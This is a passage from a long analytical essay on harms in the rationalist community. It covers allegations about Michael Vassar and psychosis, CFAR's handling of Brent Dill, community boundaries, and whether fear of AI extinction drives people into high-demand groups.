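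She herself guesses that Soares and Yudkowsky each contributed more to her psychosis than Vassar did, but she calls the guess highly uncertain and doubts that dividing the causes among individuals makes much sense. She is also a friend of Vassar's and says he helped her in ways no one else did. Earlier in 2017, during a drug trip, she thought that "Michael Vassar is God" and told a couple of people about it. She remembers it as a good trip with no paranoia afterwards. Still, the thought suggests that he had a larger place in her mind that year than she implied by attributing only "a small minority" of the influences to him.

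### Did he find vulnerable people or make them vulnerable?

Davis suspected a selection effect, in which the pattern came from who talked to Vassar rather than from what Vassar did to them. Vassar had once told him that he sought out people high in psychoticism, a personality trait that the psychologist Hans Eysenck associated with a liability to psychosis. Breakdowns would be unusually common among friends chosen this way, even if Vassar did nothing to cause them. Alexander wrote of "the very high rate" at which conversations with Vassar ended in breakdowns, but he had no figure, and calculating one would require counting the people who talked to Vassar and were fine.

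The selection effect isn't a complete excuse, though. Alexander fell back on a simpler explanation, that Vassar is very good at spotting people on the verge of psychosis and then suggests that they take drugs. On this account, Vassar wouldn't need to be unusually persuasive, and the way he selects people would be part of the problem.

Davis thought there was nothing sinister in looking for people likely to understand you. He compared it with a project that spent $28,000 giving copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* to winners of maths contests. Another commenter answered that mathematical ability helps a reader assess arguments on either side, whereas psychoticism might only make them more likely to agree. This difference seems real, and it matters more when the people being sought are also easier to hurt.

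The most useful testimony in the thread came from the man who had attacked a mental health worker and hijacked her car. He said he had spoken very little with Vassar but had built a mental model of him. One night in a hotel, trying to steady himself, he performed a mental act that he interpreted as giving this imagined Vassar substantial influence over his thoughts, and he got much worse. Two people who had asked around after the arrest found no evidence of the drug use that was rumoured to be responsible.

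He does not directly blame Vassar, who he thinks could hardly have foreseen this, but he thinks Vassar's way of upending people's picture of reality can seriously harm some of them. He also cites acute physical and mental stress, other difficulties in his life at the time, and the strain of concluding that an apocalypse will kill everyone you care about.

His story fits Alexander's update much better than the original comment, because he learned most of what he knew about Vassar from other people. It also makes it hard to say whether the crises came from Vassar or the mainstream. In the case with the clearest link to Vassar, the person affected says that part of the stress came from expecting an apocalypse, and MIRI exists to prevent one.

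### Can talking to someone cause a psychosis?

Taylor's cleverest reply was a dilemma about how strongly people can subtly influence each other. If the influence is weak, Leverage's members were wrong to fear that others were planting harmful "mental objects" in them, but the charge that Vassar causes psychotic breaks by talking has no merit either, and the campaign against him is basically a witch hunt. If the influence is strong, the charge is plausible, but Leverage's fears were somewhat plausible too, and people should study the phenomenon instead of laughing at it.

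She thought Alexander was being inconsistent, because he relied on strong influence to explain the breakdowns yet treated her talk of demons as a psychiatric emergency. He later explained that he had meant such talk might be a symptom of psychosis, and that the psychosis would be the emergency. She also pointed out that people in the thread were congratulating themselves on being less crazy than Leverage, which had isolated people over their supposed mental influence, even though some in the thread wanted to isolate Vassar from his friends for the same reason.

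Alexander agreed that this was "very awkward". He would like to assume that adults can use reason to decide whom to listen to. But if that always worked, he argued, the members of Heaven's Gate, the group that ended in mass suicide in 1997, would have concluded that it was bad for them and left. He thought that anyone who believes in cults has already accepted some creepier idea, such as charisma or brainwashing. He hated to admit this, because evangelicals could use the same reasoning to justify kidnapping and "deprogramming" a friend who had become an atheist. He denied that he was calling for Vassar to be isolated. He conceded that his position was somewhat inconsistent, but he preferred that to forcing it to be consistent too early.

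Another commenter defended him by suggesting that people's ability to harm others through conversation might vary enormously. It would then be silly to worry about 99.99 per cent of people but reasonable to worry about the rest, and if Vassar is one of the exceptions, there is no contradiction. Taylor answered that there must then be a reason for the variation, which would be well worth investigating. She added that some people at Leverage might also belong to the 0.01 per cent, and that she had felt strange mental effects in sessions with former Leverage members that she had never felt with Vassar, Salamon or ordinary therapists.

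The commenter's reply makes Alexander's position consistent, but it gives no reason to think that Vassar is one of the exceptions. Several people in the thread had met him and were not harmed. One found him captivating until the "fairy dust" wore off and his claims began to look silly. Others didn't see why he attracted so much attention. If the effect of talking to him varies this much, some of the variation probably comes from differences among the listeners.

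One commenter who had talked with Vassar suggested how that might work. He had met many rationalists whose sense of being a good person depended on their work in effective altruism or AI safety. When he proposed starting a company with some unemployed programmers, one would consider only a company that worked on making AI safe, and thought everything else was irrelevant. Vassar argues, very persuasively, that the work done at places like MIRI is not what those places claim it is. A listener whose sense of being good depends on that work may, if they come to believe him, conclude that they are evil. The commenter had seen several people describe their breakdowns in just those words.

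Taylor's delusion that she was intrinsically evil would fit this, but it would fit her own explanation equally well, since MIRI had warned her for a year that her ideas were dangerous. The commenter also predicted that the people who broke down would have identified with the cause more strongly than average, but nobody in the thread had the data to check this.

His suggestion shows that the dilemma goes wrong because Taylor treats influence as one thing that is either strong or weak, although she allowed that there could be a spectrum. Persuading someone that their life's work is a fraud is an ordinary way to hurt them. They may stop sleeping, which Taylor notes is a common cause of psychosis, and they may also take drugs. None of this requires anyone to plant an object in someone else's mind. So a person can consistently believe that talking with Vassar harmed some people, that talking with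 people at Leverage harmed others, and that Leverage's theory of how it happened was wrong.

The dilemma is a much better objection to the stronger version of the charge. Some people in the thread wrote as though listening to Vassar too much predictably produces psychosis. Others blamed him in the case of a man he had barely spoken to. Both claims require him to have had an unusual kind of influence, and there was little more evidence for that than for the kind of influence Leverage feared.

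### Does blaming Vassar clear the mainstream?

Even if Alexander's original comment was right in every detail, the mainstream would still have to account for its own role, because Vassar came from within it. One of Taylor's harshest critics in the thread, who posts as Viliam, agreed that Vassar was more directly responsible for her suffering than MIRI or CFAR. But he thought the two organizations' greatest mistake was associating with Vassar at all, because this gave him social approval and easy access to the people who were later hurt. He added that they were no longer making that mistake.

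Vassar's standing had been very high. Besides heading MIRI's predecessor, he ran its conferences, the Singularity Summits. Viliam remembered Yudkowsky praising his intelligence constantly. According to another commenter, Yudkowsky has said that he based the cynicism of Professor Quirrell, the sinister teacher in his *Harry Potter* story, partly on Vassar. (One reader pointed out, reasonably, that this isn't an unqualified endorsement.)

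Taylor thinks this history explains whatever unusual influence he had. She wrote that people who set up a social scene are the best placed to change what its members think. The 2026 forum post that accuses Vassar of manipulating people also says he strongly and deliberately shaped MIRI's early culture before MIRI distanced itself from him. Since a friend and a fierce opponent both say Vassar helped shape the community, he probably did. It is much harder to say which of its habits came from him, or whether those habits had anything to do with breakdowns that happened years after he left the job.

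An organisation isn't normally to blame for everything a former director says after he leaves, especially when much of it is an attack on the organisation. On this account, MIRI's share of the blame would be fairly small. It gave Vassar a reputation among the people who would later find him persuasive, and few of them would have listened as readily to a stranger. If the commenter's suggestion about identity is correct, there is a further share of blame, because Vassar's arguments could only devastate people who believed that their worth depended on the mission, and they had picked up that belief in the mainstream or close to it.

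Alexander's explanation also doesn't cover the two former MIRI employees who, by Taylor's account, had little to do with Vassar or LaSota. And Salamon's admission that CFAR forced debugging on some of its staff would be just as damaging even if Vassar had caused all the psychoses.

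## Did open boundaries let harmful groups recruit, and what did organisers do?

Viliam's complaint that MIRI and CFAR gave Vassar social approval and access to vulnerable people is part of a broader argument about the community's boundaries. Almost anyone can join the rationalist community and nobody can expel them from all of it, so a persuasive person with a harmful theory can find followers and keep them. The case of Brent Dill, who led the Burning Man camp Black Lotus, is the best test of this argument because CFAR later published a detailed account of how it dealt with him.

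### Borrowed trust

The community has no membership list, and anyone can host a meetup or start a group house. CFAR chooses who attends its workshops, but its staff also mixed with alumni, volunteers and friends at reunions and parties after workshops. CFAR's *January Newsletter* (2019) records that 180 "alumni and friends" came to the August 2018 reunion. A newcomer at a gathering like that could not easily tell who worked for CFAR, who had once volunteered for a weekend, and who had come with a housemate.

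A manipulative person can gain trust without holding an official position, by spending time with people who do. This seems to have happened with Dill. In its March 2019 account, CFAR reported that many people said they had met him at a CFAR event or trusted him more because they had seen him at one.

Such a person is also hard to exclude. The host of one meetup can turn someone away, but the host of the next may never hear about it. One organiser who handles complaints has pointed out that the community has no single membership list or point of entry, so a panel can enforce a ban only on websites and at venues that have agreed to let it.

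Many members also valued this openness for its own sake. Sarah Constantin wrote in a 2017 essay, quoted in dubsartur's *Weird Internet Communities*, that the Berkeley community had, in practice, a core value of "unconditional tolerance of weirdos". She meant this largely as praise. The community was a haven for outcasts, and its members had set up shared houses and were starting to develop ways to resolve disputes.

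Openness can't be the whole explanation, though. Folk-dance groups are just as open and have the same trouble excluding people, and nobody accuses them of producing a series of high-demand groups. A clear boundary evidently doesn't protect the people inside it, either. Taylor's *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* contrasts Leverage's clear boundary with CFAR's blurred one, but in Brennan's judgement CFAR doesn't seem to have become as dysfunctional as Leverage. Taylor still gives a good reason to want clearer boundaries. She thought that blurred ones spread responsibility around, which doesn't help anyone in a crisis.

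### How Dill became an insider

Dill first commented on LessWrong in 2012, and two years later he joined one of the community's shared houses in Berkeley. He helped organise a solstice celebration and the Burning Man camp. By CFAR's count, he attended two of its workshops, worked as a volunteer or contractor at three other programmes, and came to two alumni reunions and at least three after-parties. He said he sought friendships with CFAR's staff to raise his social standing. He also told several of them that he wanted to take "control of CFAR", which most of them understood as an unwanted offer of help.

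Many of the staff, including some of his friends, found his behaviour or writing manipulative or unethical at times. They kept him out of several events for this reason, but they decided case by case rather than by a consistent policy. None of them thought to look up his old writing online. CFAR says that if they had, they might have discovered that several earlier communities had thrown him out.

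This history doesn't fit the open-boundary argument very well. Dill got into programmes that had an application process or a staff list, run by an organisation that was entitled to refuse him and sometimes did. For CFAR's own events, the problem was that the people who controlled admission didn't use their authority consistently.

Black Lotus was different, since no rationalist institution controlled who could camp at Burning Man. According to Brennan's interviewees, Dill taught that people choose everything for hidden, selfish reasons, men mostly to get sex and women mostly to get resources for their children. He would dissect outsiders' choices to expose the selfish motive, and if an outsider was popular or respected, he would point out, or make up, ways they exploited weaker people. One interviewee thought this teaching did more harm than the violations of sexual boundaries or the pressure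 to take drugs, and took a long time to trust other people again.

Dill also controlled what his followers heard when they objected to something he had done. He would ask a few other followers what they thought, and even if three said he was wrong, he would send the fourth to talk to the objector. A member who accepted his account of human nature would have had little reason to seek a second opinion elsewhere, because they would expect any outsider to be selfish and dishonest too.

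Brennan concludes that Black Lotus would have been fine without Dill, and one former member still cherishes the times when Dill wasn't there. Former members of Leverage, by contrast, told Brennan that no single person was to blame for what went wrong in its worst research groups. If excluding someone could have prevented serious harm in any of the offshoots, it was most likely in Black Lotus.

### The summer camp and the disputes council

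The clearest warning came in 2017, when Dill helped at ESPR, a summer programme for high-school students that CFAR helped to run. After persuading a CFAR staff member to ask the camp's director for permission, he invited a student, a minor, to leave early and join him at Burning Man. Other staff stepped in to stop it, but the student had already decided not to go. The student doesn't believe the episode did any harm.

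CFAR did not invite Dill to any more youth programmes, but it let him attend other events. It later said that letting him attend was a mistake and that choosing him as camp staff had been an obvious error. Nobody at CFAR knew of any abuse allegations when they chose him, but many had already noticed that he could be manipulative and dismissive of ordinary ethical norms.

In the same year, CFAR set up the Alumni Community Disputes Council (ACDC) to hear complaints and recommend responses. It had three volunteer members, one of whom worked for CFAR. In a newsletter at the end of 2017, CFAR invited alumni to email the council about anyone who was "a public menace" or harming people in the community.

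One of Dill's former partners went to the council in January 2018 and accused him of abuse. In April the council recommended against banning him, and CFAR's leaders followed its advice. Dill attended two CFAR after-parties in the period after she complained.

The leaders did not know what she had alleged when the council asked them to approve a recommendation, because the council had left the allegations out of its report to protect people's privacy. CFAR has since said that the leaders should have noticed something was wrong anyway, because the report repeated Dill's usual stories about himself almost word for word and "largely read like a pro-Brent press release". CFAR's *August Newsletter* (2018) still recommended the council to alumni as a place to share concerns.

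In September 2018 three posts on the website Medium made the allegations public. The council had already heard most of what was in the first post, but not the other two. It responded by emailing a number of people in the community. In the email it named the accuser, who had trusted the council to be discreet, and wrongly claimed that the posts contained nothing new. Two days later CFAR provisionally banned Dill from all its activities, disbanded the council and apologised.

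CFAR therefore took about eight months to ban Dill after his former partner complained, but its leaders acted in the same month they learned what she had said. They might well have acted in the spring if the council had told them. The council is harder to excuse, because its members had heard her allegations and still thought no ban was needed. mingyuan, in *Community misconduct disputes are not about facts*, argues that people in such disputes rarely disagree about what happened. That may be true of the council, but its report did not give CFAR's leaders the facts they needed.

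### CFAR's account of its mistakes

CFAR's September statement described the ban as a precaution that implied no judgement of Dill. By March 2019 CFAR had concluded that the allegations were credible, and said it believed he had physically, sexually and emotionally abused at least two partners. This finding did not come from a court. In *Brent Dill*, the blogger defenderofthebasic rejects it, writing that Dill did nothing wrong and that nobody has bothered to check the story. He says he has met Dill, tested him in his own community and is honoured to work with him. His experience is evidence of how Dill behaves there, but it can't show what happened in relationships years earlier.

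CFAR blamed its failure on two main causes. It had spent a lot of time improving its workshops and very little on vetting volunteers and guests. It had also relied too much on its staff's judgement, when it needed procedures that would work even if someone was manipulating the staff. Some staff felt that Dill had persuaded them to ignore their gut reactions to him. The council had not researched how to investigate abuse and had no policy on when to contact an accused person's other former partners. Contacting them could have revealed a pattern.

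This is an unusually frank document for an organisation to publish about itself. Some community members had advised against releasing it because its length and detail might suggest that CFAR felt largely responsible for the harm Dill had done. CFAR denied being largely responsible. It knew of no serious harm resulting from his dealings with CFAR, but said it would unfortunately not be surprised to learn of some.

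CFAR's frankness came late, however. One reader complained that it had seemed to reveal as little as it could get away with, and to say more only under public pressure. The March account's lead author replied that checking it for bias with Salamon had probably taken more than a hundred hours. A critic then accepted that the account was candid but objected to the six-month wait. The critic argued that in September CFAR must already have known about Dill's volunteering, his friendships with staff and his behaviour at the youth camp, but that its early statements made its mistakes seem much milder than they were.

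CFAR said it had reformed its policies on hiring, admissions and conduct. The critic wanted an outside review because readers had only CFAR's word that the reforms worked. According to the Timelines Wiki, CFAR held no fundraiser in 2018 because of the controversy, and a $150,000 grant in April 2019 helped it through the resulting shortfall.

### Why Vassar was harder to exclude

Organisers had much more trouble agreeing about Vassar. According to a comment under *Evil is bad, actually*, the Berkeley community centre REACH banned him in late 2018 or early 2019. In February 2019 Salamon wrote that she regretted having encouraged people to keep listening to him. She said a friend had complained to her as early as 2011 that Vassar was steering effective altruists into the wrong careers by exaggerating how special they were. She said the complaint matched what she had seen herself.

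Alexander banned Vassar from Slate Star Codex meetups and listed the ban on his blog, but the list disappeared when he deleted the blog in 2020. He later admitted that he hadn't publicised the ban very well, because he was trying not to destroy Vassar's reputation. As a result, an organiser who apparently didn't know about the ban invited Vassar to speak at an online Slate Star Codex meetup, and nobody who saw the announcement on LessWrong objected. The organiser has since taken responsibility and said he wouldn't invite Vassar again. Another organiser, in Berlin, where Vassar had lived for a while, complained that the emails Alexander's team sent to meetup hosts never mentioned a ban.

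Salamon then changed her mind and apologised for her part in Vassar's ostracism, which she now considered unjust and harmful to him and the community. He had been criticising her and many others in the community, and she thought her dislike of this had influenced her without her realising it at the time. She still disliked how much he yelled, but she wanted organisers to let him into the meetups. She thought the way to protect adults from a manipulative speaker was to give them more information, without discouraging them from talking to him.

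Her apology shows a serious risk of firm boundaries, because the people who decide on a ban may be the ones the banned person has been criticising. It doesn't establish whether Vassar harmed anyone.

He is still only partly excluded. Lightcone, which runs LessWrong and the Berkeley conference venue Lighthaven, has kept him out of its own events since about 2021, according to an organiser in the 2026 thread. Another commenter met him at an after-party at Lighthaven in 2025. The organisers explained that they rarely ban anyone from the whole site, that groups renting it set their own safety policies, and that being there should not be taken as a sign of good standing. Others objected that many visitors would miss this distinction. They are probably right, because people assumed Dill was in good standing when they saw him at CFAR events.

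Some evidence suggests that partial exclusion works anyway. One commenter who has lived in Berkeley since 2022 had not seen Vassar's name on an event or a shared document since 2023, and thought the community had exiled its obviously bad actors, though this person also tends to choose wholesome company. People connected with Vassar said he had bought a ticket to the 2024 Manifest conference, but *My experience at the controversial Manifest 2024* cites an organiser who said he never came.

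One organiser of dances and effective-altruist events has a convincing explanation for why the Dill and Vassar cases went differently. The organiser argues that a community without a centre can fully remove someone only if almost anyone who looked into the behaviour would agree it was bad, and if detailed accusations are public so that doubters can check them. The posts about Dill met both conditions. The complaints about Vassar were spread over several threads and varied widely in kind and seriousness, and some, such as the charge that he induced psychosis, were very hard to evaluate.

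This method is hard on accusers, who must describe painful experiences in public and may face retaliation or a lawsuit. Panels are supposed to spare them this, but the council that heard the complaint against Dill revealed the accuser's name. Ben Hoffman defended the public method in *Why I am no longer supporting REACH* (2018). He had withdrawn his support after REACH asked a friend of his to stay away. He approved of how people had handled Dill, which was to publish what they had seen and felt so that others could decide for themselves. He objected to leaving such decisions to a central body that answers to almost nobody.

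### Isolation and shunning

Brennan's interviewees worried more about isolation than about openness. Asked how people can tell that their project isn't a cult, one replied that the people in it regularly leave the house, and the office too if there is one. People normally check whether a belief is reasonable by seeing what others think of it. Someone who meets only four people, all of whom believe it, will get the impression that everyone does.

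Dill isolated his followers on purpose, but Leverage's researchers became isolated more or less by accident. They lived together, which saved money, and mostly made friends and dated within the group. Leverage provided meals and transport, handled their post, and looked after them when debugging sessions brought on a mental health crisis. Some researchers found themselves helpless in the wider world after they left.

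Leverage was also reluctant to fire people, and moved those who fitted badly from one research group to another. As a result, some people stayed even though its techniques were harming them, as did some who were harming others. The groups kept their research secret from one another, so the healthier ones couldn't act as a check on the rest.

The wider community made this isolation worse. When Leverage's staff talked about their jobs at rationalist parties, they ended up having to justify or apologise for their employer. So they went to fewer parties and lost touch with people who might have noticed that something was wrong. Brennan doesn't say how often this happened or when it began, and sharing a house, a job and a dating pool would have limited their contact with outsiders anyway. But the guests who challenged them made it harder for Leverage's members to leave, while probably thinking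 they were holding the organisation to account.

One interviewee thought the community had also failed struggling newcomers by no longer helping them. In this person's view, early rationalists helped less functional members learn useful skills and become independent, but once they were doing well themselves, they "pulled the ladder up behind them" and wanted to spend time only with people whose lives were in order. Anyone who offered help could then easily exploit the newcomers who still needed it.

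Brennan is not sure this is right. The early community had its failures too, and Brennan sees today's community giving a lot of support to people who are traumatised, neurodivergent or transgender, but failing many others. Still, one Black Lotus member's story fits the interviewee's account. He had been stuck in a dead-end job for years when Dill told him he was smart and could take charge of building the camp. He was good at it, and felt capable in a way he never had before. A community can let anyone come to its parties and still leave it to someone like Dill to offer newcomers something worthwhile to do.

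### Would firmer boundaries have prevented harm?

CFAR could have banned Dill after the 2017 youth camp, or refused him earlier if someone had looked into his past. Either step would have reduced the credibility he got from its events, and would probably have warned a few people off. But CFAR had no power to close his camp or end his relationships, and the former partner who complained in January 2018 was describing abuse that had already happened.

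A ban can also pass the problem on to someone else. If CFAR is right that several communities had expelled Dill before he came to Berkeley, each of them protected its own members but not the people he met next. Since the rationalist community expelled him, another community has welcomed him. A shared list of banned people would help, and some organisers have discussed one, but they quickly ran into questions about who would choose the names, how to stop people from adding personal enemies, and what to do about libel suits.

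Firmer boundaries would probably have made things worse at Leverage. It had its own premises, leaders and money, so no rationalist organiser could have expelled anyone from it. Organisers could only have stopped inviting its staff, which would have isolated its members further.

Leaders and followers call for different policies. Brennan advises people who have a friend in a group that is going wrong to keep up the friendship, have normal conversations, and avoid attacking the friend or demanding that they defend the group. Organisers can follow this advice and still strictly ban someone like Dill. After the allegations became public, CFAR informed the students from the youth camp and their parents, but it describes no similar effort to reach the members of Black Lotus.

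## Does belief in extreme stakes push people into high-demand groups?

People in the high-demand groups may have followed bad leaders because they thought the world was at stake.

The argument is that people who believe AI may soon end humanity conclude that little else matters. Few of them can get a job that helps, so the rest attach themselves to any project or person that promises them a part in the rescue, and they make sacrifices they would otherwise refuse.

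### Does each step follow?

The mainstream believes that AI may end humanity, and many of its members don't think the chance is remote. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), the psychologist Steven Pinker cites estimates by Scott Alexander of between one in five and one in three. Pinker is sceptical of such forecasts, but the belief is hard to dismiss as a delusion confined to rationalists. As Yudkowsky points out in his April 2026 essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, a few hundred computer scientists, Nobel laureates and others have signed a statement that ranks the danger with nuclear war. Telling rationalists to stop worrying is therefore a weak remedy.

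Other things still matter even if Alexander's higher figure is right. Humanity would have a two-in-three chance of surviving AI, and a nurse's patients will need her in the meantime either way. But many people feel as though little else matters. In *Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles*, Anna Salamon (2020) wrote that over twelve years she had talked with a few hundred people who were coming to take these scenarios seriously. She guessed that the process was often more disruptive than losing a childhood religion. Some could no longer enjoy the beach with their friends or see the point of their day jobs. Others agonised over whether they could buy a hot cocoa when the money might do something important. People who were coping well had less reason to discuss it with her, so her impression may be too gloomy.

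The shortage of useful work is real, though Brennan gives no figures for it. Many believers lack the skills for AI policy or technical research. Brennan thinks the Sequences make this worse by implying that anyone who learns to think well can solve their own problems and join the small elite shaping humanity's future. That idea appeals most to people with serious problems, who are often the least able to do the work. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post marking a year since the book of that name, wrote that "we need all hands on deck". They were only asking readers to pass on free e-books, but a reader who takes the phrase literally and can't find a job in the field may feel useless.

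The last step, joining a high-demand group, is the weakest part of the argument. According to Brennan, the luckier people in this position are repeatedly rejected or drift between small grants and badly run nonprofits, and only the unlucky ones end up in a dysfunctional group. Fear of extinction gives people no particular reason to choose the group over the nonprofit.

Brennan suggests that belief in extreme stakes might push people into high-demand groups because those who think their procrastination or trauma keeps them from preventing human extinction will do almost anything to fix it. A group that offers to repair their minds then has an obvious appeal that an ordinary employer lacks. Salamon also noticed people deciding that AI was so important that they should defer to "some random person at MIRI" about their own careers, and people in that frame of mind could just as easily defer to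 Dill.

### Acting on what you believe

Many people hold alarming beliefs without changing how they live. Rationalists are less likely to do this, because they admire people who act on their conclusions.

They call one of these virtues "taking ideas seriously", which means noticing everything that follows from a belief and acting on it. Brennan, writing as ozymandias (2025), passes on a summary in *Taking Ideas Seriously (Effective Altruism Definitions Sequence)* that has two principles: do the maths, and pay attention to the maths. By this standard, someone who knows that lottery tickets lose money should not buy one. A related virtue, "agency", means pursuing your goals even when that requires doing something unusual or breaking the rules. Many rationalists are also consequentialists, who think the right act is the one with the best results. For them, a large enough benefit can in principle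 outweigh almost any harm.

These norms have sometimes served the community well, since people can't get better results than everyone else without doing something different. Brennan points out that rationalists were right about covid while others were still saying that masks didn't work, and that they were among the first to warn about AI.

Generations of people have kept a job, slept at night and seen their parents at Christmas, so these customs have a safety record that a new theory lacks. Someone who gives them up because of a theory risks being wrong about it, and the risk is greater if they took the theory on trust from a friend who seems to have thought about it a lot. Jessica Taylor told Brennan that rationalists "do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities". This habit is fairly harmless by itself. Effective altruists also defer to one another, and Brennan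 thinks the result is some poorly thought-out opinions about charities. The habit becomes dangerous when someone defers to a person who wants to exploit them.

### Eight thousand lives for a year of your time

Consequentialists usually compare risky options by expected value, weighing each outcome by its probability. Suppose a leader tells a recruit that if she gives up her job, her savings and most of her sleep for a year, she will raise humanity's chance of survival by one in a million. With about eight billion people alive, her sacrifice looks as good as saving 8,000 people for certain. Even if it killed her, it would seem to save 7,999 more lives than it took. The leader could lower the chance to one in a billion, and her death would still seem to save eight lives. If she also counts future generations, he can lower it almost indefinitely. The same calculation appears to justify hurting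 somebody else.

Philosophers call the extreme case Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance of getting it seems worth the money. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Alexander wrote that he had never heard a coherent argument against this reasoning and had never met anyone who fully acted on it. He found that reluctance commendable, even in the smartest people he knew.

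The recruit's calculation depends on the chance that her own year of sacrifice makes the difference. That chance is tiny, and in this example the leader made up the figure. Defenders of the mainstream can fairly object that worrying about AI is nothing like this, since a one-in-five danger isn't minuscule. But one in five is the chance of the disaster, which is separate from the chance that her sacrifice prevents it.

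Nobody has the data to tell whether a recruit who gives up a year has a one in a million or a one in a trillion chance of saving everyone alive. At one in a trillion, she would save less than a hundredth of a life on average. Neither she nor the group's leader is a neutral judge of the odds, because the leader gains a devoted follower and she gets to feel that she matters.

Shrinking the probability to allow for such errors may not change the answer. If only one in a thousand people who reach a conclusion like hers is right, the 8,000 lives become eight, and the sacrifice still looks worthwhile. But the project could also make extinction more likely. Exhausted researchers make mistakes, and a scandal could stop politicians from listening to anyone who worries about AI. If the project has a one-in-a-million chance of saving everyone and a two-in-a-million chance of dooming everyone, its expected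 value is minus 8,000 lives. The recruit can't measure either chance, so she doesn't know whether she is helping at all. She can be fairly sure only of what she is giving up.

### Genius, heroism and guilt

Dill's followers heard a version of this reasoning. According to Brennan, he convinced some people that he was an extraordinary genius who would achieve fantastic things once he stopped being depressed. He also convinced them that they should spend whatever time, money and emotional energy it took to cure him, because the world would gain more from a healthy Dill than they would lose. Brennan adds that sex was among the things that would supposedly help.

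For this to work, Dill has to be a genius, depression has to be what is holding him back, his followers have to be able to cure it, and he then has to do something enormously good. If each had an independent one-in-ten chance of being true, the chance of all four being true would be one in ten thousand. Followers who found each claim plausible could easily miss this. Brennan advises people to trust a chain of reasoning less as it gets longer and more abstract, especially if it concludes that they may hurt someone or that nothing else matters.

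This is Brennan's clearest example of someone using large stakes to get other people to make sacrifices. Brennan doesn't say it had anything to do with AI, and any sufficiently grand promise would have worked too.

An interviewee who knew the Zizians thought the prospect of AI catastrophe gave them "a story in which they matter", where doing strange things and standing up for themselves was justified. Believing that every action has great meaning is empowering, but it can also make a person obsessed with whether they are bad. He thought it also distorted their sense of proportion, so that a gunfight with the police might feel no more important than a quarrel about the washing-up. Brennan says that Leverage's researchers also felt like some of the most important people who had ever lived. Most work on AI risk is paperwork and small changes to code, which doesn't suit someone who wants to be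 a hero.

But the guilt may come first. Kaj Sotala, replying to Salamon, wrote that he had suffered most of the disruptions she described, including no longer believing he had a right to rest. He traced them to older feelings of guilt and worthlessness. He had reasoned the same way, with no AI involved, when depressed and suicidal friends clung to him for help. Rationalist ideas gave him new evidence that he was worthless, and he suspected they would have disturbed him less if he hadn't half believed it already. He also suspected that the ideas attract people like him because they hope working hard enough will make the guilt stop. His account points partly to a selection effect, but the ideas still made things worse for him.

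Most of Brennan's interviewees insisted that the core of the problem was what people believed, more than isolation or manipulation. But the beliefs Brennan describes are mainly Leverage's theories of the mind, Dill's view that everyone is selfish, and the Zizians' decision theory. Most people who fear AI hold none of these, so the interviews are weaker evidence than they seem that belief in extreme stakes pushes people into such groups. High stakes can explain why someone would make great sacrifices to act on one of these theories, but not why anyone found it convincing.

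### Rules for people who can't trust their own judgement

Yudkowsky saw part of this danger early. In his 2008 essay *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, he argued that humans run on "corrupted hardware". Evolution may have favoured people who sincerely believed they were seizing power for the good of the tribe and then used it to benefit themselves. If so, feeling that it would be right to seize power is poor evidence that it would be. He proposed paradoxical rules, such as "do not murder even for the good of the tribe". He defended them on consequentialist grounds, arguing that because human judgement is unreliable, people get better results by keeping such rules than by working out each case afresh.

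Yudkowsky took up an obvious objection in *Ethical Injunctions*, also from 2008. Someone who knows about corrupted hardware could redo the calculation with a correction for it, and rob the bank if the answer still favours robbing it. He replied that the second calculation may be as corrupt as the first, and that some kinds of act go disastrously wrong for reasons the person deciding never considered. He noticed that people who think they are smarter than their ethics always want looser rules rather than stricter ones. But he wasn't sure he could endorse an injunction that held in every situation.

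In *What Deontological Bars?*, Alexander argues, without relying on evolution, that everyone should accept a ban on assassination because far more people think they are brilliant forecasters than really are. He includes the few whose forecasts are good. He treats "don't kill people" as the easy case. He keeps finding counterexamples to principles for identifying the other forbidden acts, and the version he settles on still needs a lot of interpretation.

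These rules are a good answer to anyone who wants to kill or steal for humanity's sake. They are much less useful to a recruit whose leader wants her to give up her savings and sleep. She isn't attacking anyone, and a rule against murder can't help her decide when she has given enough. Most members of high-demand groups are probably more like her than like someone who wants to kill or steal.

*Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles* addresses her problem more directly. Salamon compares people who start to take AI risk seriously with people who have just become atheists and briefly wonder why they should get out of bed. For the people worried about AI, their old reasons for resting or being honest don't seem to apply to a world that may be about to end, so they have to find new ones. She thinks good reasons exist, and that many reasons for honesty apply even more strongly when the stakes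 are high.

She also thought CFAR had caused some of the trouble. People arrive at workshops with habits that protect them from nonsense, such as an instinctive distaste for certain people and organisations, or a reluctance to put one goal above all others. The same habits can stop them from thinking about AI at all. A teacher who wants to help them think about it may therefore weaken these habits, leaving participants worse at detecting some false claims later.

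Salamon calls this kind of problem a "reality-masking puzzle", because people get better at it by hiding part of the world from themselves. For example, as a maths tutor she had learned, without realising it, to prompt her students to act as though they understood her, and so stopped noticing when they didn't. She guessed that there was a significant but not overwhelming amount of such masking around CFAR.

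This is strong evidence that the mainstream made some people easier to exploit, because it comes from the person who had led CFAR. A manipulative leader benefits when followers have learned to question their own distaste, as some of CFAR's staff found with Dill.

### Did the mainstream teach caution as firmly as danger?

Yudkowsky published his warnings in the Sequences, and a page that collects the essays on *Ethical Injunctions* lists eight of them.

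CFAR has a weaker record. In January 2020, Salamon named three questions that had shaped its work: whether AI will transform the world, how to get people's minds to engage with that possibility, and how to stay humane and grounded while doing so. The second had played an especially large role for most of CFAR's history, but the third had done so only for the past year or so. So for roughly its first seven years, CFAR seems to have put more effort into making the stakes feel real than into helping people live with them.

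The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed her essay because he had often met people who considered this kind of disorientation proper and thought less of anyone who didn't share it. In 2025 Brennan was still asking rationalists to consider talking about ethical injunctions, and not to act as if people who can't work in AI safety have pointless lives. Brennan would probably not have needed to give this advice if the community already did both.

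Its leaders have been much more emphatic about violence. In April 2026 federal prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man over a firebomb attack on the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. According to court papers cited in *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026), he was carrying a document about "our impending extinction". The campaign group PauseAI said he had posted about 34 messages on its forum but had no role in the group. If the allegations are true, fear of extinction may have helped push him towards violence without any high-demand group being involved.

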